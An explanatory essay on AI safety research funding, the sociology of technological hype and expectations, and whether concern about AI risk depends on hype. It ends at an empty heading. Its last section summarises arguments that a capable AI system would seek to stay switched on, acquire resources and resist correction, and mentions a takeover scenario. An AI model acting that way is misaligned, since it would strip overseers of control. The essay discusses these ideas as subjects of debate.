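# Technology hype, AI winters and the staying power of AI safety research

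## What could rise and fall, and who pays for AI safety research

AI safety research is work to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Other researchers evaluate systems by testing what they can do and how they behave, or guard them against misuse, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. Others study governance, meaning the laws, standards and company rules that apply to AI. Some of this work deals with faults in products already on sale, and some prepares for systems that nobody has built yet. The case for funding the latter depends heavily on what one expects AI to become.

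An AI winter is a period of several years in which funding for AI and interest in it fall after researchers and companies fail to deliver what they promised. Historians usually count two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. Hardly anyone did AI safety research in either period, so nobody has yet seen how a winter affects it.

"Downturn" is a looser term that covers any marked fall in AI share prices, investment, expectations or public interest. A downturn may last only weeks, and one of these can fall while the others hold steady, so the term means little unless the speaker says what has fallen.

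Persistence is how much of a field's money, staff and institutions remains some years after expectations fall. A field with 1,000 researchers at its height and 600 five years later has kept 60% of its staff. It may have kept a much larger or smaller share of its money, and some of its institutions may have survived by turning to other work.

Safety concern is the belief, among researchers, funders, officials or the public, that advanced AI could do grave harm and that work to prevent it is worth paying for. People can believe the first part without the second. A legislator, for example, may think AI is dangerous but see no reason to spend public money on studying it.

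### Four things that can move separately

When people say AI is "booming" or "cooling", they mix together at least four quantities. Capability is what AI systems can do, which researchers measure with benchmarks and real tasks. Expectations are shared, publicly stated claims, hopeful or cautionary, about what AI will do later. Company valuations are what investors think AI firms are worth. Public attention is how much voters, journalists and politicians think and talk about AI.

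AI capability can rise while share prices fall, as happened within a week in January 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at much lower cost. Investors feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips. On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell 17%, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

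The distinction matters because each quantity would affect safety research differently. A fall in valuations would affect it mostly by reducing donors' wealth and company budgets. A long stall in capability would affect it more slowly, by changing how dangerous people think AI is. Concern about safety is separate from these four quantities, and people disagree about how much it depends on them.

### The grantmakers

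Three kinds of employer pay people to do AI safety research: grant-funded nonprofits and universities, government bodies, and AI companies. The grants are the easiest to count. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026, compares what each large funder gave in 2025 with what it will probably give in 2026. It also has a row for Manifund itself, a small funder that runs a website where donors pick projects.

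| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Its own statement |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target in hiring materials, since withdrawn |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Its stated maximum |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100m | Plan in a job advertisement |
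| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Results of its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Giving so far, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not given | about $10m | A pledge of €50m over three to seven years |
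| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Giving so far, extended to a full year |
| Long-Term Future Fund and successor | $1.2m | $4m | Money left at closure, plus fundraising |

The rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These sums are rough, but a threefold rise in one year is too large to be due to bookkeeping alone.

Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than 70% of the 2025 sum and a little over half of the 2026 one. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. AI is one of many causes it supports. The organisation, whose chief executive is Alexander Berger, is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

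The field depends on the Moskovitz fortune more than the table suggests, because the thirteen rows are not all independent sources of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds in which part-time advisers recommend projects. Until 2026 it did this for one donor, the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn. In 2026 Moskovitz joined as a second donor and supplied $29 million of the $63 million in the main round. The fund had expected that round to total between $14 million and $28 million. Both men are also among the first donors to Lightcone Commons, a new fund with a similar procedure.

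The largest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, and almost all of its wealth was in OpenAI equity, according to a New York Times account of its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Manifund classes none of that giving as AI safety, so the foundation's figure for 2025 is zero. The $250 million for 2026 is a guess that starts from a statement by Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the foundation's "AI resilience" programme. He wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* (June 2026) that the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of recipients.

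Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. The evidence for its expected jump from $60 million to $200 million is weak, because the $200 million was an aim in recruitment material that Longview has since taken down. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave $10 million to 27 academic projects in 2025. Three more of its calls for AI safety proposals closed in 2026, but it had announced no winners as of 1 November.

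The Long-Term Future Fund, which had specialised since 2017 in small grants to individuals and new projects, shrank and then closed while all this money was arriving. Until 2024 it gave $5 million to $6 million a year, in 100 to 200 grants. In 2025 it made only 20 grants, and in August 2026 it closed with about $3.7 million unspent. Its outgoing managers blamed the closure partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and to work close to policy. About $2.8 million of the unspent money is for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million went to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

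So a funder can disappear during a boom for reasons unrelated to hype. In this case, other funders stepped in. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began large-scale grantmaking only in 2026, had made 1,276 small grants worth $9.15 million by November. But BlueDot received $25.6 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, the field's dominant donor, so some of the small grants that once came from a separate fund now come indirectly from Coefficient Giving.

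### What the figures miss

BlueDot's grants also show how the table can count the same dollar twice, first when Coefficient Giving pays BlueDot and again when BlueDot pays a researcher. The Long-Term Future Fund's contribution to Lightcone Commons raises the same problem. Manifund acknowledges the overlap and judges that it doesn't much change the overall picture. That seems right for the total, because Coefficient Giving's own row is so large, but the overlap is a bigger problem for counting independent funders.

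By contrast, missing grants make the totals too low. Coefficient Giving's public database omits its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for a new alignment organisation named Resolution, and a grant of more than $70 million to the research group Redwood Research. Existing entries also change. In the second half of September 2026, the 2025 total for one of the two Coefficient funds that Manifund adds together fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified grants.

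The totals also depend on what counts as AI safety. Manifund's $409 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is the total for those two funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's own figure, in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, is $351 million for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The $58 million difference is nearly as much as Longview gave that year. For the Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on an online forum about effective philanthropy, classified the 2025 recipients by their website descriptions and put the AI share at about 86%. That would reduce the fund's $35 million to roughly $30 million. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme is harder to divide because it covers engineered pandemics, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the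 safety of AI models. Without a list of grants, outsiders can't tell how much goes to each.

Money committed in one year may also be spent over several. Coefficient Giving says it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, but the Redwood money covers two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, covers three. Part of the 2026 figure will therefore pay salaries in 2027 and later. As a result, the year's jump looks larger than the growth in actual work, and some organisations already have funding promised for years when the mood may have changed.

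Manifund also keeps *Trace*, a public database of individual grants, which has similar weaknesses. AI software assigned most of its cause-area labels, and Manifund enters its best guess where a funder does not report its giving. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Trace lists $25 million for 2026, while the bulletin lists $40 million. *Announcing Trace* reports that the database held $2.8 billion of AI safety funding from all years at its launch in August 2026. By November it held $3.5 billion. Some of that increase is new giving, and some of the rest may be grants from earlier years that Manifund had only just found.

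Manifund deliberately counts only grants, so its largest omission is what AI companies spend on salaries and computing for their own safety teams.

### Governments and companies

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best funded government body among those with a clear published budget. It tests leading AI systems before their release and researches how to control them. It reports funding of £66 million (nearly $90 million) per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for the institute on 24 October 2026. Budget packages often cover several years, so this sum can't simply be added to the annual figure. The announcement followed security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which had put governments under pressure to act, according to Hürriyet Daily News's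 *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Public funding can therefore grow in response to alarming events as well as excitement about the technology.

The American counterpart is much smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the center's funding at $11 million and describes a request to raise it to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year. Congress had not approved the increase as of the update's presentation in June, and the same request would cut NIST's total funding from $1.18 billion to $854 million, excluding projects that members of Congress had added. Only part of the center's work is safety research, since its stated aims include speeding up American AI innovation as well as testing for cyber, chemical and biological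 threats. In November 2026, ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

The two bodies' regular budgets total about $100 million a year, around a twentieth of what Manifund expects grantmakers to give in 2026. Other countries have institutes too, so governments' overall share is larger, but philanthropy pays for much more of this work than these two governments do. Berger told Smith that Redwood and organisations like it "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", and that government institutes have struggled to keep their staff. Berger has an obvious interest in the importance of philanthropy, but at least one example supports the point about staff. Geoffrey Irving, whom the AI Security Institute's website listed as its chief scientist in mid-2026,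 leads Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient Giving's $160 million.

Much less information is available about spending by the companies. Zaremba writes that AI companies are "investing substantial resources in model safety" but gives no figure. The company figures in Manifund's bulletin are for support to outsiders. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing time that it values at $250 million over five years, and Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, has set aside $5 million for safety research. Neither figure shows how many people work on safety inside the leading laboratories, or what would happen to their jobs if revenue fell short.

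The three kinds of employer are financially connected. The AI Security Institute runs a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences. A university researcher's salary may therefore depend on a government, a company and a foundation at once, and a downturn in any of the three could affect it.

Coefficient Giving, the field's biggest funder, is spending much more, partly because it now expects transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, sooner than it did before. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking attributes this change to rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, personal experience of using AI, and "unprecedented revenue growth at frontier AI companies". The same person thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if such AI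 is a long way off.

Whether that would hold in practice depends on two questions. Does concern about safety rise and fall with hype, meaning expectations that run well ahead of what a technology delivers? And if the hype ended, what would keep safety research going?

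## How shared expectations direct research money and careers

Since the 1990s, a group of sociologists has studied how talk about a technology's future changes what people do in the present. They call a claim an expectation only if people share it publicly and act on it. A chemist's private hunch becomes an expectation when it appears in a ministry's call for grant proposals, because other people then have to respond to it. These researchers are more interested in who repeats a claim, and what they do as a result, than in whether it is true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this as a shift from "looking into the future to looking at the future".

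Scholars who study shared expectations founded the Expectations Network in 2002. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is a journal editorial about their approach. The field's classic cases come from chemistry, medicine and energy, so they apply to AI safety research only by analogy.

Expectations matter most when a technology is radically new, because nobody knows in advance whether it will work, what people will use it for or who will buy it. Konrad and Ruef (2007), in *Hopes, Hypes & Disappointments*, argue that shared expectations then let separate organisations coordinate, as settled standards and markets do in older industries. A boiler manufacturer will not develop a new kind of boiler unless it thinks suppliers will make the parts and gas companies will want the product, and the suppliers and gas companies are watching the manufacturer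 in turn.

Ruef and Markard (2005) note that organisations that doubt a technology may still take part because others are doing so. Konrad and Ruef add that some want to free-ride on other people's efforts or to look progressive. A field can therefore attract more money than its backers' private beliefs would justify, and it can lose that money quickly if backers see others leaving.

### From promise to obligation

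The central idea of this literature is the promise-requirement cycle, which comes from Van Lente's *Promising technology* (1993). Once a promise is accepted, it becomes a task that researchers must fulfil and funders must support. Van Lente traced this cycle at three scales: a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology, and the worldwide race to build high-definition television.

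Membranes are the best example, because a research field grew up around them while the technology was still mostly a possibility. A membrane is a thin barrier that lets some substances through and holds others back. Kidney dialysis machines use membranes, as do many plants that turn seawater into drinking water.

The cycle starts with a promise broad enough to interest people who have little else in common. For membranes, the promise might be that industry could separate liquids and gases by filtering them, saving much of the energy it spends on boiling and distilling them. At this point nobody can show whether the claim is true for most uses.

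If enough people repeat the promise, they begin to share an agenda. They divide the general claim into specific problems, such as making a membrane that does not clog or one that survives hot solvents. Polymer chemists and water engineers now have a reason to attend the same meetings and to describe themselves as membrane technologists. Van Lente calls the result a "social world" built around the promise of a future technology.

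A research agenda lets funders set money aside for membranes and judge proposals by whether they address the agreed problems, without asking what membranes earn today. A failed experiment is then no longer a reason to stop. At AKZO, expectations shaped the research agenda and protected the project from being cut.

But protection creates obligations. Researchers who accepted money to build a membrane that does not clog have to build one, and the official who approved the money has to defend the decision. People who promised nothing also come under pressure. For example, once several countries were racing to build high-definition television, a government that wanted to stay out had to explain why.

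Good results then lead to more specific promises and more money. If the results are poor, researchers and funders negotiate. Researchers may persuade funders that success is merely late, or that the original aim was wrong and a similar one is achievable. Funders withdraw only if they reject these explanations, so disappointment depends on argument as well as on test results.

The cycle is also why careers change more slowly than opinions. A student who spends four years on membranes graduates with skills, contacts and publications that are worth most inside the field. A university that has appointed a professor of membrane technology has a post to fill when that professor retires. People in these positions have good reasons to keep repeating the promise, and many sincerely believe it.

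### Who is certain and who is not

People who fund or use research are often more confident about it than the people who do it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who wrote a history of nuclear missile guidance, called this pattern a "certainty trough", in which uncertainty is lowest at a middle distance from the laboratory. As Brown and Michael explain it, uncertainty is high among the researchers, who have watched experiments fail and know how much judgement goes into each result. It is low among users of the research, who receive the conclusions without the doubts, and rises again among outsiders who back a rival technology or object on moral, economic or political grounds.

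Brown and Michael tested the idea on xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. In the early 1990s, new ways of altering animals' genes seemed to offer a way to stop the human immune system from rejecting pig organs, and one leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. Rejection turned out to be much harder to prevent than expected. About a decade after the excitement began, Brown and Michael interviewed scientists, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives about what they had believed.

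Almost everyone told the same story of early promise followed by disappointment. A government regulator recalled that whole-organ transplants had seemed "just round the corner", so the regulatory body had recruited a transplant surgeon but no neurologists or neurosurgeons, even though animal cells might also have been useful in treating the brain. The forecast was wrong, but it determined which expertise the regulators could draw on.

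The interviewees disagreed about whether stem cells would avoid the problems of xenotransplantation. The head of a kidney patients' organisation reported that patients had given up on animal organs and now put their hopes in stem cells. A kidney surgeon who had worked on xenotransplantation expected stem cells to avoid its problems, because putting a pig kidney into a person was "an unnatural thing to do" and growing human cells was not. A biotechnology researcher expected stem cells to hit the "same brick walls", and blamed the pressure scientists are under to exaggerate when they need money.

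So the same failure can support opposite forecasts. People who blame it on something peculiar to the old technology can transfer their hopes to the next one with little embarrassment, while those who blame the way scientists raise money have reason to doubt the next one too. Brown and Michael found the second explanation mostly among people close to laboratory work, as the certainty trough would suggest. But they drew on what they call a "small fieldwork snapshot", and the surgeon in their study, who had done research in the old field, fits the pattern only because they count him as distant from the new one.

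Scientists who are cautious in the laboratory often speak with great certainty to investors, which complicates the trough. Brown and Michael argue that one person can be both a researcher who knows the difficulties and an entrepreneur who uses the research to raise money. Little restrains entrepreneurs' claims, because they can profit from a rising share price long before anyone learns whether the product works, while investors, patients and policymakers bear most of the harm if it does not.

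### Is there a hype cycle?

The best-known account of what happens next is the hype cycle, a curve drawn in 1995 by Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consulting firm Gartner. Expectations of a new technology rise quickly to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall sharply into a "trough of disillusionment", and then rise gradually to a "plateau of productivity". Fenn first meant the curve to warn companies against buying too early, but it has since become a common way to reassure people that a slump will pass.

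The curve is hard to test, partly because its vertical axis has no fixed meaning. Some versions measure "expectations" and others "visibility". The early peak mostly reflects how much people talk about a technology, while the later plateau mostly reflects how much they use it. Using the curve also risks circular reasoning. Brown and Michael point out that people often treat high expectations as the sign that a technology is young, and then explain the high expectations by its youth.

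The curve has done poorly when researchers have checked it. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in the company's own technology databases and found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports. The blog post *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes a reviewer who went through every Gartner chart of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". The reviewer blames selective memory, since people remember the technologies that were once overhyped and are now in use, and forget the rest. Gartner chose which technologies to chart, so the review covers only those that had already attracted attention.

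Comparisons suggest that the shape of a hype cycle depends on the technology. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, examined internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance at less extreme cold than earlier superconductors. They concluded that the patterns "vary a lot" and that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depends on how broad and narrow expectations fit together. *On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (2015) compares hybrid cars with fuel-cell cars. Hybrids could use existing petrol stations, but fuel-cell cars needed a new network of hydrogen stations, so their backers had a strong incentive to raise expectations.

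A rise followed by a fall is common enough to plan for. A recovery is much less certain, because the evidence doesn't show that a technology, or a research field attached to it, must come back.

### Fuel cells after the excitement

For AI safety, the more useful evidence is what researchers and funders do after the press loses interest. The best-documented case is the stationary fuel cell, a device that turns natural gas or hydrogen into electricity and heat for buildings. Ruef and Markard counted articles about fuel cells in German-language national newspapers from 1994 to 2004, read what journalists predicted, and compared the trend in coverage with the number of specialist conference days each year. Konrad and Ruef extended the work to company projects and public programmes.

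| Period | Press coverage | What the press expected | What researchers and companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1998 | Few articles, with a marked rise from 1997 | Great advantages, described in general terms | Only Sulzer Hexis and Vaillant were developing fuel-cell heaters |
| 1999–2001 | Steep rise to a peak in 2001 | Home heating units on sale very soon | Several more European manufacturers entered around 2000 |
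| From 2002 | Sharp fall | No sales before 2010, but good long-term prospects | Conference days peaked in 2002, then fell moderately and levelled off |

Press coverage peaked at an unusually high level for an energy technology. In 2001 the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* published about 120 articles on fuel cells, compared with 170 on the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, in 1997. Journalists also overlooked early signs of trouble. Newspapers kept reporting that success was close even after some manufacturers missed their target of selling heaters by 2001.

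The technology was far from ready. In 2003 the same newspaper reported that fuel-cell heaters lasted about two years, compared with twenty for ordinary heaters, and cost €20,000 to €50,000 per kilowatt. Vaillant's managing director said they would be competitive at about €1,000.

Yet activity held up much better than coverage. Delay explains only part of this. Organisers plan conferences up to two years ahead, and approved research programmes run for a fixed term, but new public programmes also appeared after the peak. By 2005 nearly every German state had one for hydrogen and fuel cells. In 2007, Konrad and Ruef listed ten company projects active in Germany and had recent news of all but two. Sulzer Hexis closed in 2005, but a successor took over its work and was testing four units of a new model.

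Konrad and Ruef give two reasons for this persistence. First, only some of the expectations had fallen. They distinguish specific expectations about a product or project, general ones about a type of technology, and broad "frames", which are society's reasons for wanting the technology at all. People no longer expected fuel-cell heaters within a few years, but they still wanted clean, secure energy and still thought fuel cells might supply it. Second, people had set up networks, associations, committees and public funding schemes during the boom, and these continued to support the research after press coverage faded.

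The evidence is limited because conference days are an indirect measure of research, the follow-up lasted only about five years, and similar timing does not show why any particular company stayed or left. Ruef and Markard called for more work on how expectations affect decisions.

Konrad, Markard and colleagues (2012), in *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment*, found that the pace and direction of fuel-cell work changed with expectations, as did the mix of organisations doing it. How strongly an organisation responded depended on how well the technology fitted its wider strategy, how much it relied on outside approval, and its role in the field. Bakker and Budde, in *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes*, describe a harsher outcome for hydrogen researchers, who struggled to raise money after a decade of hype, especially from private sources. Many in that community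 blamed their own earlier exaggerations.

These findings are compatible if public programmes and private investors behave differently. Government money arrived late and stayed for years, while private investors could leave at any time. The number of projects can also stay high while each one loses staff and budget.

### Do warnings behave like promises?

Most research on expectations concerns hopes. AI safety research depends heavily on a warning, so it matters whether the same process applies.

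A warning can bring strangers together around a list of problems, persuade funders to protect work that has no immediate use, and oblige people to show that they acted. The sociologist Richard Tutton has studied the pessimistic statements that biotechnology companies make to investors about how they might fail. These statements appear alongside the companies' promises and can help promote the technology by making a company look candid. They can also protect the company from lawsuits.

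The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a sharper criticism in 2007, when writing about the ethics of nanotechnology. He objected to "if-then" arguments, such as the claim that if scientists could one day enhance the human brain without limit, then society must urgently decide how to handle it. Such arguments turn a remote possibility into a problem that demands attention now. In his view, ethical concern is scarce, so time spent on imagined technologies is taken from real ones. A warning of this kind also makes the promise it criticises more credible, because both assume that the technology will work.

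Nordmann's objection is strongest where there is no evidence that a capability is on its way. It is weaker where researchers can observe early forms of the danger in existing systems, or where precautions take so long that waiting for proof would make them useless. The objection justifies asking for evidence of the "if", but it doesn't justify dismissing every warning about the future.

Warnings are also harder to prove right or wrong than promises, which affects funding. A company that promises a heater by 2001 either delivers it by then or doesn't. When a predicted harm fails to arrive, the warning may have been wrong, the harm may be late, or people may have prevented it. Those who gave the warning can rarely prove which explanation is correct.

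Promises also tend to attract wealthier backers than warnings do. A company that expects to sell a technology has a direct reason to pay for research on it, while heeding a warning often means accepting costs or delays. Brown and Michael cite Michael Mulkay's study of parliamentary debates on embryo research, in which appeals to hope proved especially hard to attack. This is evidence from a single debate, but it suggests that appeals to fear do not automatically win arguments over funding.

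### What this implies for AI safety research

If AI safety research follows the same pattern, its funding and staff numbers should fall later than public attention. Some of its large grants cover two or three years, like the programmes that kept fuel-cell research going. A year of steady budgets after an AI crash would therefore be weak evidence that the field would last. Whether funders renewed those grants would be a better test.

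The effect should also depend on which expectation failed. If AI companies missed their revenue targets but most people still expected very powerful systems within ten years, safety concern might hardly change. If people instead concluded that such systems were many decades away, the case for preparing now would weaken even if the companies were making good profits. So concern should follow expected capability more closely than company valuations.

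The certainty trough suggests that funders and officials would change their minds more abruptly than researchers. Funders and officials hear conclusions more often than doubts, so bad news surprises them more. Researchers would have expected some setbacks and would have careers to protect. The analogy is loose, because many funders of AI safety employ technical staff and are closer to the research than a kidney patient is to a stem-cell laboratory.

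A downturn would hurt some organisations more than others. By the reasoning of Konrad and colleagues, a company team that tests products before sale should be safer than a nonprofit that prepares for systems nobody has built, because the company needs the tests for its ordinary business, while the nonprofit depends on outsiders' belief in its purpose. An institute with a legal duty to test AI systems should be safer than one that a minister set up during a period of enthusiasm and could close just as easily.

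An accident could make support for AI safety research independent of hype about AI. The security incidents that preceded Britain's extra money for its AI Security Institute would have been just as alarming if AI shares had been falling. Because safety research is built on warnings, it can gain support from bad news that would ruin a field built on hopes. This prediction would be weaker if concern rose after serious incidents only when excitement about AI was also rising.

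AI safety researchers also promise that their work can reduce the danger from AI. Under the promise-requirement cycle, funders who accept this promise will eventually want results. If funders came to believe that the research was not making AI safer, the field could lose support even while AI was advancing quickly and everyone agreed that it was dangerous.

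## Two views of whether concern about AI risk depends on hype

Some critics of the AI industry regard warnings of human extinction as a kind of advertising for it. They think the people who give these warnings accept the companies' claims about their products and will lose their audience when those claims fail. Defenders of the warnings reply that their case depends on what a sufficiently capable system could do, so a delay in building one would postpone the risk but not change the argument.

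### Criticism that feeds hype

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers promise, describes it as criticism that "both needs and feeds the hype" around a technology. According to *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Vinsel thinks critics exaggerate what a technology can do because this makes it look more dangerous.

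Emotion recognition software, which supposedly detects what people are feeling, is a good example. In 2021 the American senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* objects that this worry repeats the sellers' central claim that the software works. The worry could therefore speed up sales for hiring and criminal investigations, where a rule against political surveillance would not apply. A critic who said the software can't read emotions would have given every buyer a reason to refuse it.

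For warnings of AI catastrophe, the criti-hype argument has four premises:

1. People who warn of catastrophe accept the industry's account of how powerful AI is, or soon will be.
2. That account is wrong.
3. Repeating it makes AI more attractive to investors, governments and customers.
4. When the products disappoint, people will stop believing the warnings along with the promises.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025), attack "p(doom)", the probability a person gives to AI destroying humanity, as fantasy with no data behind it. At a US Senate forum in 2023, participants' estimates ranged from 0 to 90%. In an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender argued that "doomers" and "boosters" both think AI is imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about the outcome. Bender also complained of "citations to the future", in which people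 excuse the faults of today's AI by pointing to what later versions will do.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argued in its 2025 report that warnings about AI risk help the industry. Companies attract investment by promising artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do whatever people can. The institute thinks that talk of extinction often attracts investment too, because it presents flawed systems as all-powerful and encourages the idea that the United States must keep them from China. It compares this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws more attention to it. As evidence against the industry's account, the institute cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

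Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse*, makes a similar complaint about politicians. Some object to AI's effects on the electric grid or children's mental health, but Scherer calls them "critics, not skeptics" because they still assume AI will transform the economy.

If warnings about AI and the sales pitch for it rest on the same extrapolation, a disappointing product could damage both. In the August 2025 essay *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism*, Karpf points out that optimists and pessimists alike saw how much each model improved on the last and saw no reason for progress to slow. Karpf calls this story "load-bearing" because investors need it to justify enormous spending on data centres. After OpenAI's GPT-5 failed to amaze people that month, Karpf expected them to start judging AI tools by what they actually do, but did not expect a full AI winter.

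Karpf was mainly writing about investors. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus applies the same worry to warnings about AI risk. He fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when AGI does arrive.

The four premises are not equally strong, and there is little evidence for the premise that warnings attract investment. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) accept that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it excited investors and then alarmed people. Uuk has a stake in the answer because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Still, the hype critics have not separated the effect of the warnings from the effect of the product.

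Warnings may have more influence on governments. Marcus suspects that talk of world-changing AI made the American government more eager to control the technology, and the AI Now Institute sees the same thinking in American export controls. But those controls reduce American chip makers' sales, so a warning can shape policy without helping the whole industry.

Not all warnings rely on the industry's account. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over within a few years, extrapolates recent progress much as the companies do. But Swoboda and colleagues note that the fear of someone using AI to make a biological weapon does not assume an all-powerful machine. Marcus accepts most of the criti-hype argument and rejects forecasts of AGI within two or three years. He still wants much more safety work because he considers even 10 to 20 years "not a lot".

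The premise that the industry's account is wrong has weakened since 2025 because AI systems have become far more capable. The survey question was also only about scaling up current methods, so a researcher could doubt those methods and still expect AGI by another route.

### An argument without a date

In 1960, an impressive learning machine was one that could play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, beat the person who had programmed it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that such machines act faster than people can follow, so people may learn too late that they should have intervened. He concluded that anyone who starts a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He gave the example of a bottle factory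 programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsold bottles before realising that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener's argument includes no forecast. Some of his friends expected machines to play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make a prediction. The danger he described arises when people's understanding of machines falls behind the machines' performance, which could happen in any decade.

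In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave a reason why AI safety research might suddenly fall behind. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

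Good wrongly predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century, a forecast included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. The error shows that he underestimated how hard the machine would be to build, but it is weak evidence about whether such a machine could improve on its own design. Hype critics can still find some support in Good, who made a classic argument for concern but also promoted the technology. His paper's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

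Swoboda and colleagues set out the modern version of the argument. People find it difficult to specify exactly what they want an AI system to do. Whatever the system's goal, staying switched on and acquiring resources would usually help it reach that goal. If the system also became far more capable than people, perhaps through an intelligence explosion, it could resist correction, and people might never regain control. Critics can dispute any of these steps. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, examines each step from intelligence explosion to lethal misalignment. That dispute is about how AI would behave, so a later arrival date would not settle it.

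The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued for a decade that concern about AI risk does not depend on advanced AI being imminent. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with the political scientist Allan Dafoe in 2016, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's statement that an approaching breakthrough was "no part of the argument" in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Russell and Dafoe add that, to their knowledge, Wiener, Good and other early figures never called such AI imminent. That is a generous reading of Good, who thought it would probably arrive within 35 years. In Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* (2025), Russell again says that the case "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, says there that if AGI were possible within even 30 years, many people should be working on the problem.

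The argument still depends on somebody eventually building such a system. If researchers found good reason to think that nobody could, or not for centuries, most of the case for spending money now would disappear. A failed product can be weak evidence of this. The case for urgency depends even more directly on dates, so a campaigner who says the world has three years left cannot dismiss a fifteen-year delay as minor.

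A warning without a date is also harder to prove wrong. If its defenders respond to every disappointment in AI by predicting the danger for a later time, Bender's complaint about citations to the future applies to them. They can answer it by saying what evidence would change their minds. That evidence could be a long series of increasingly capable systems that reliably accept correction, even when they could avoid it.

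### Argument, audience and funding

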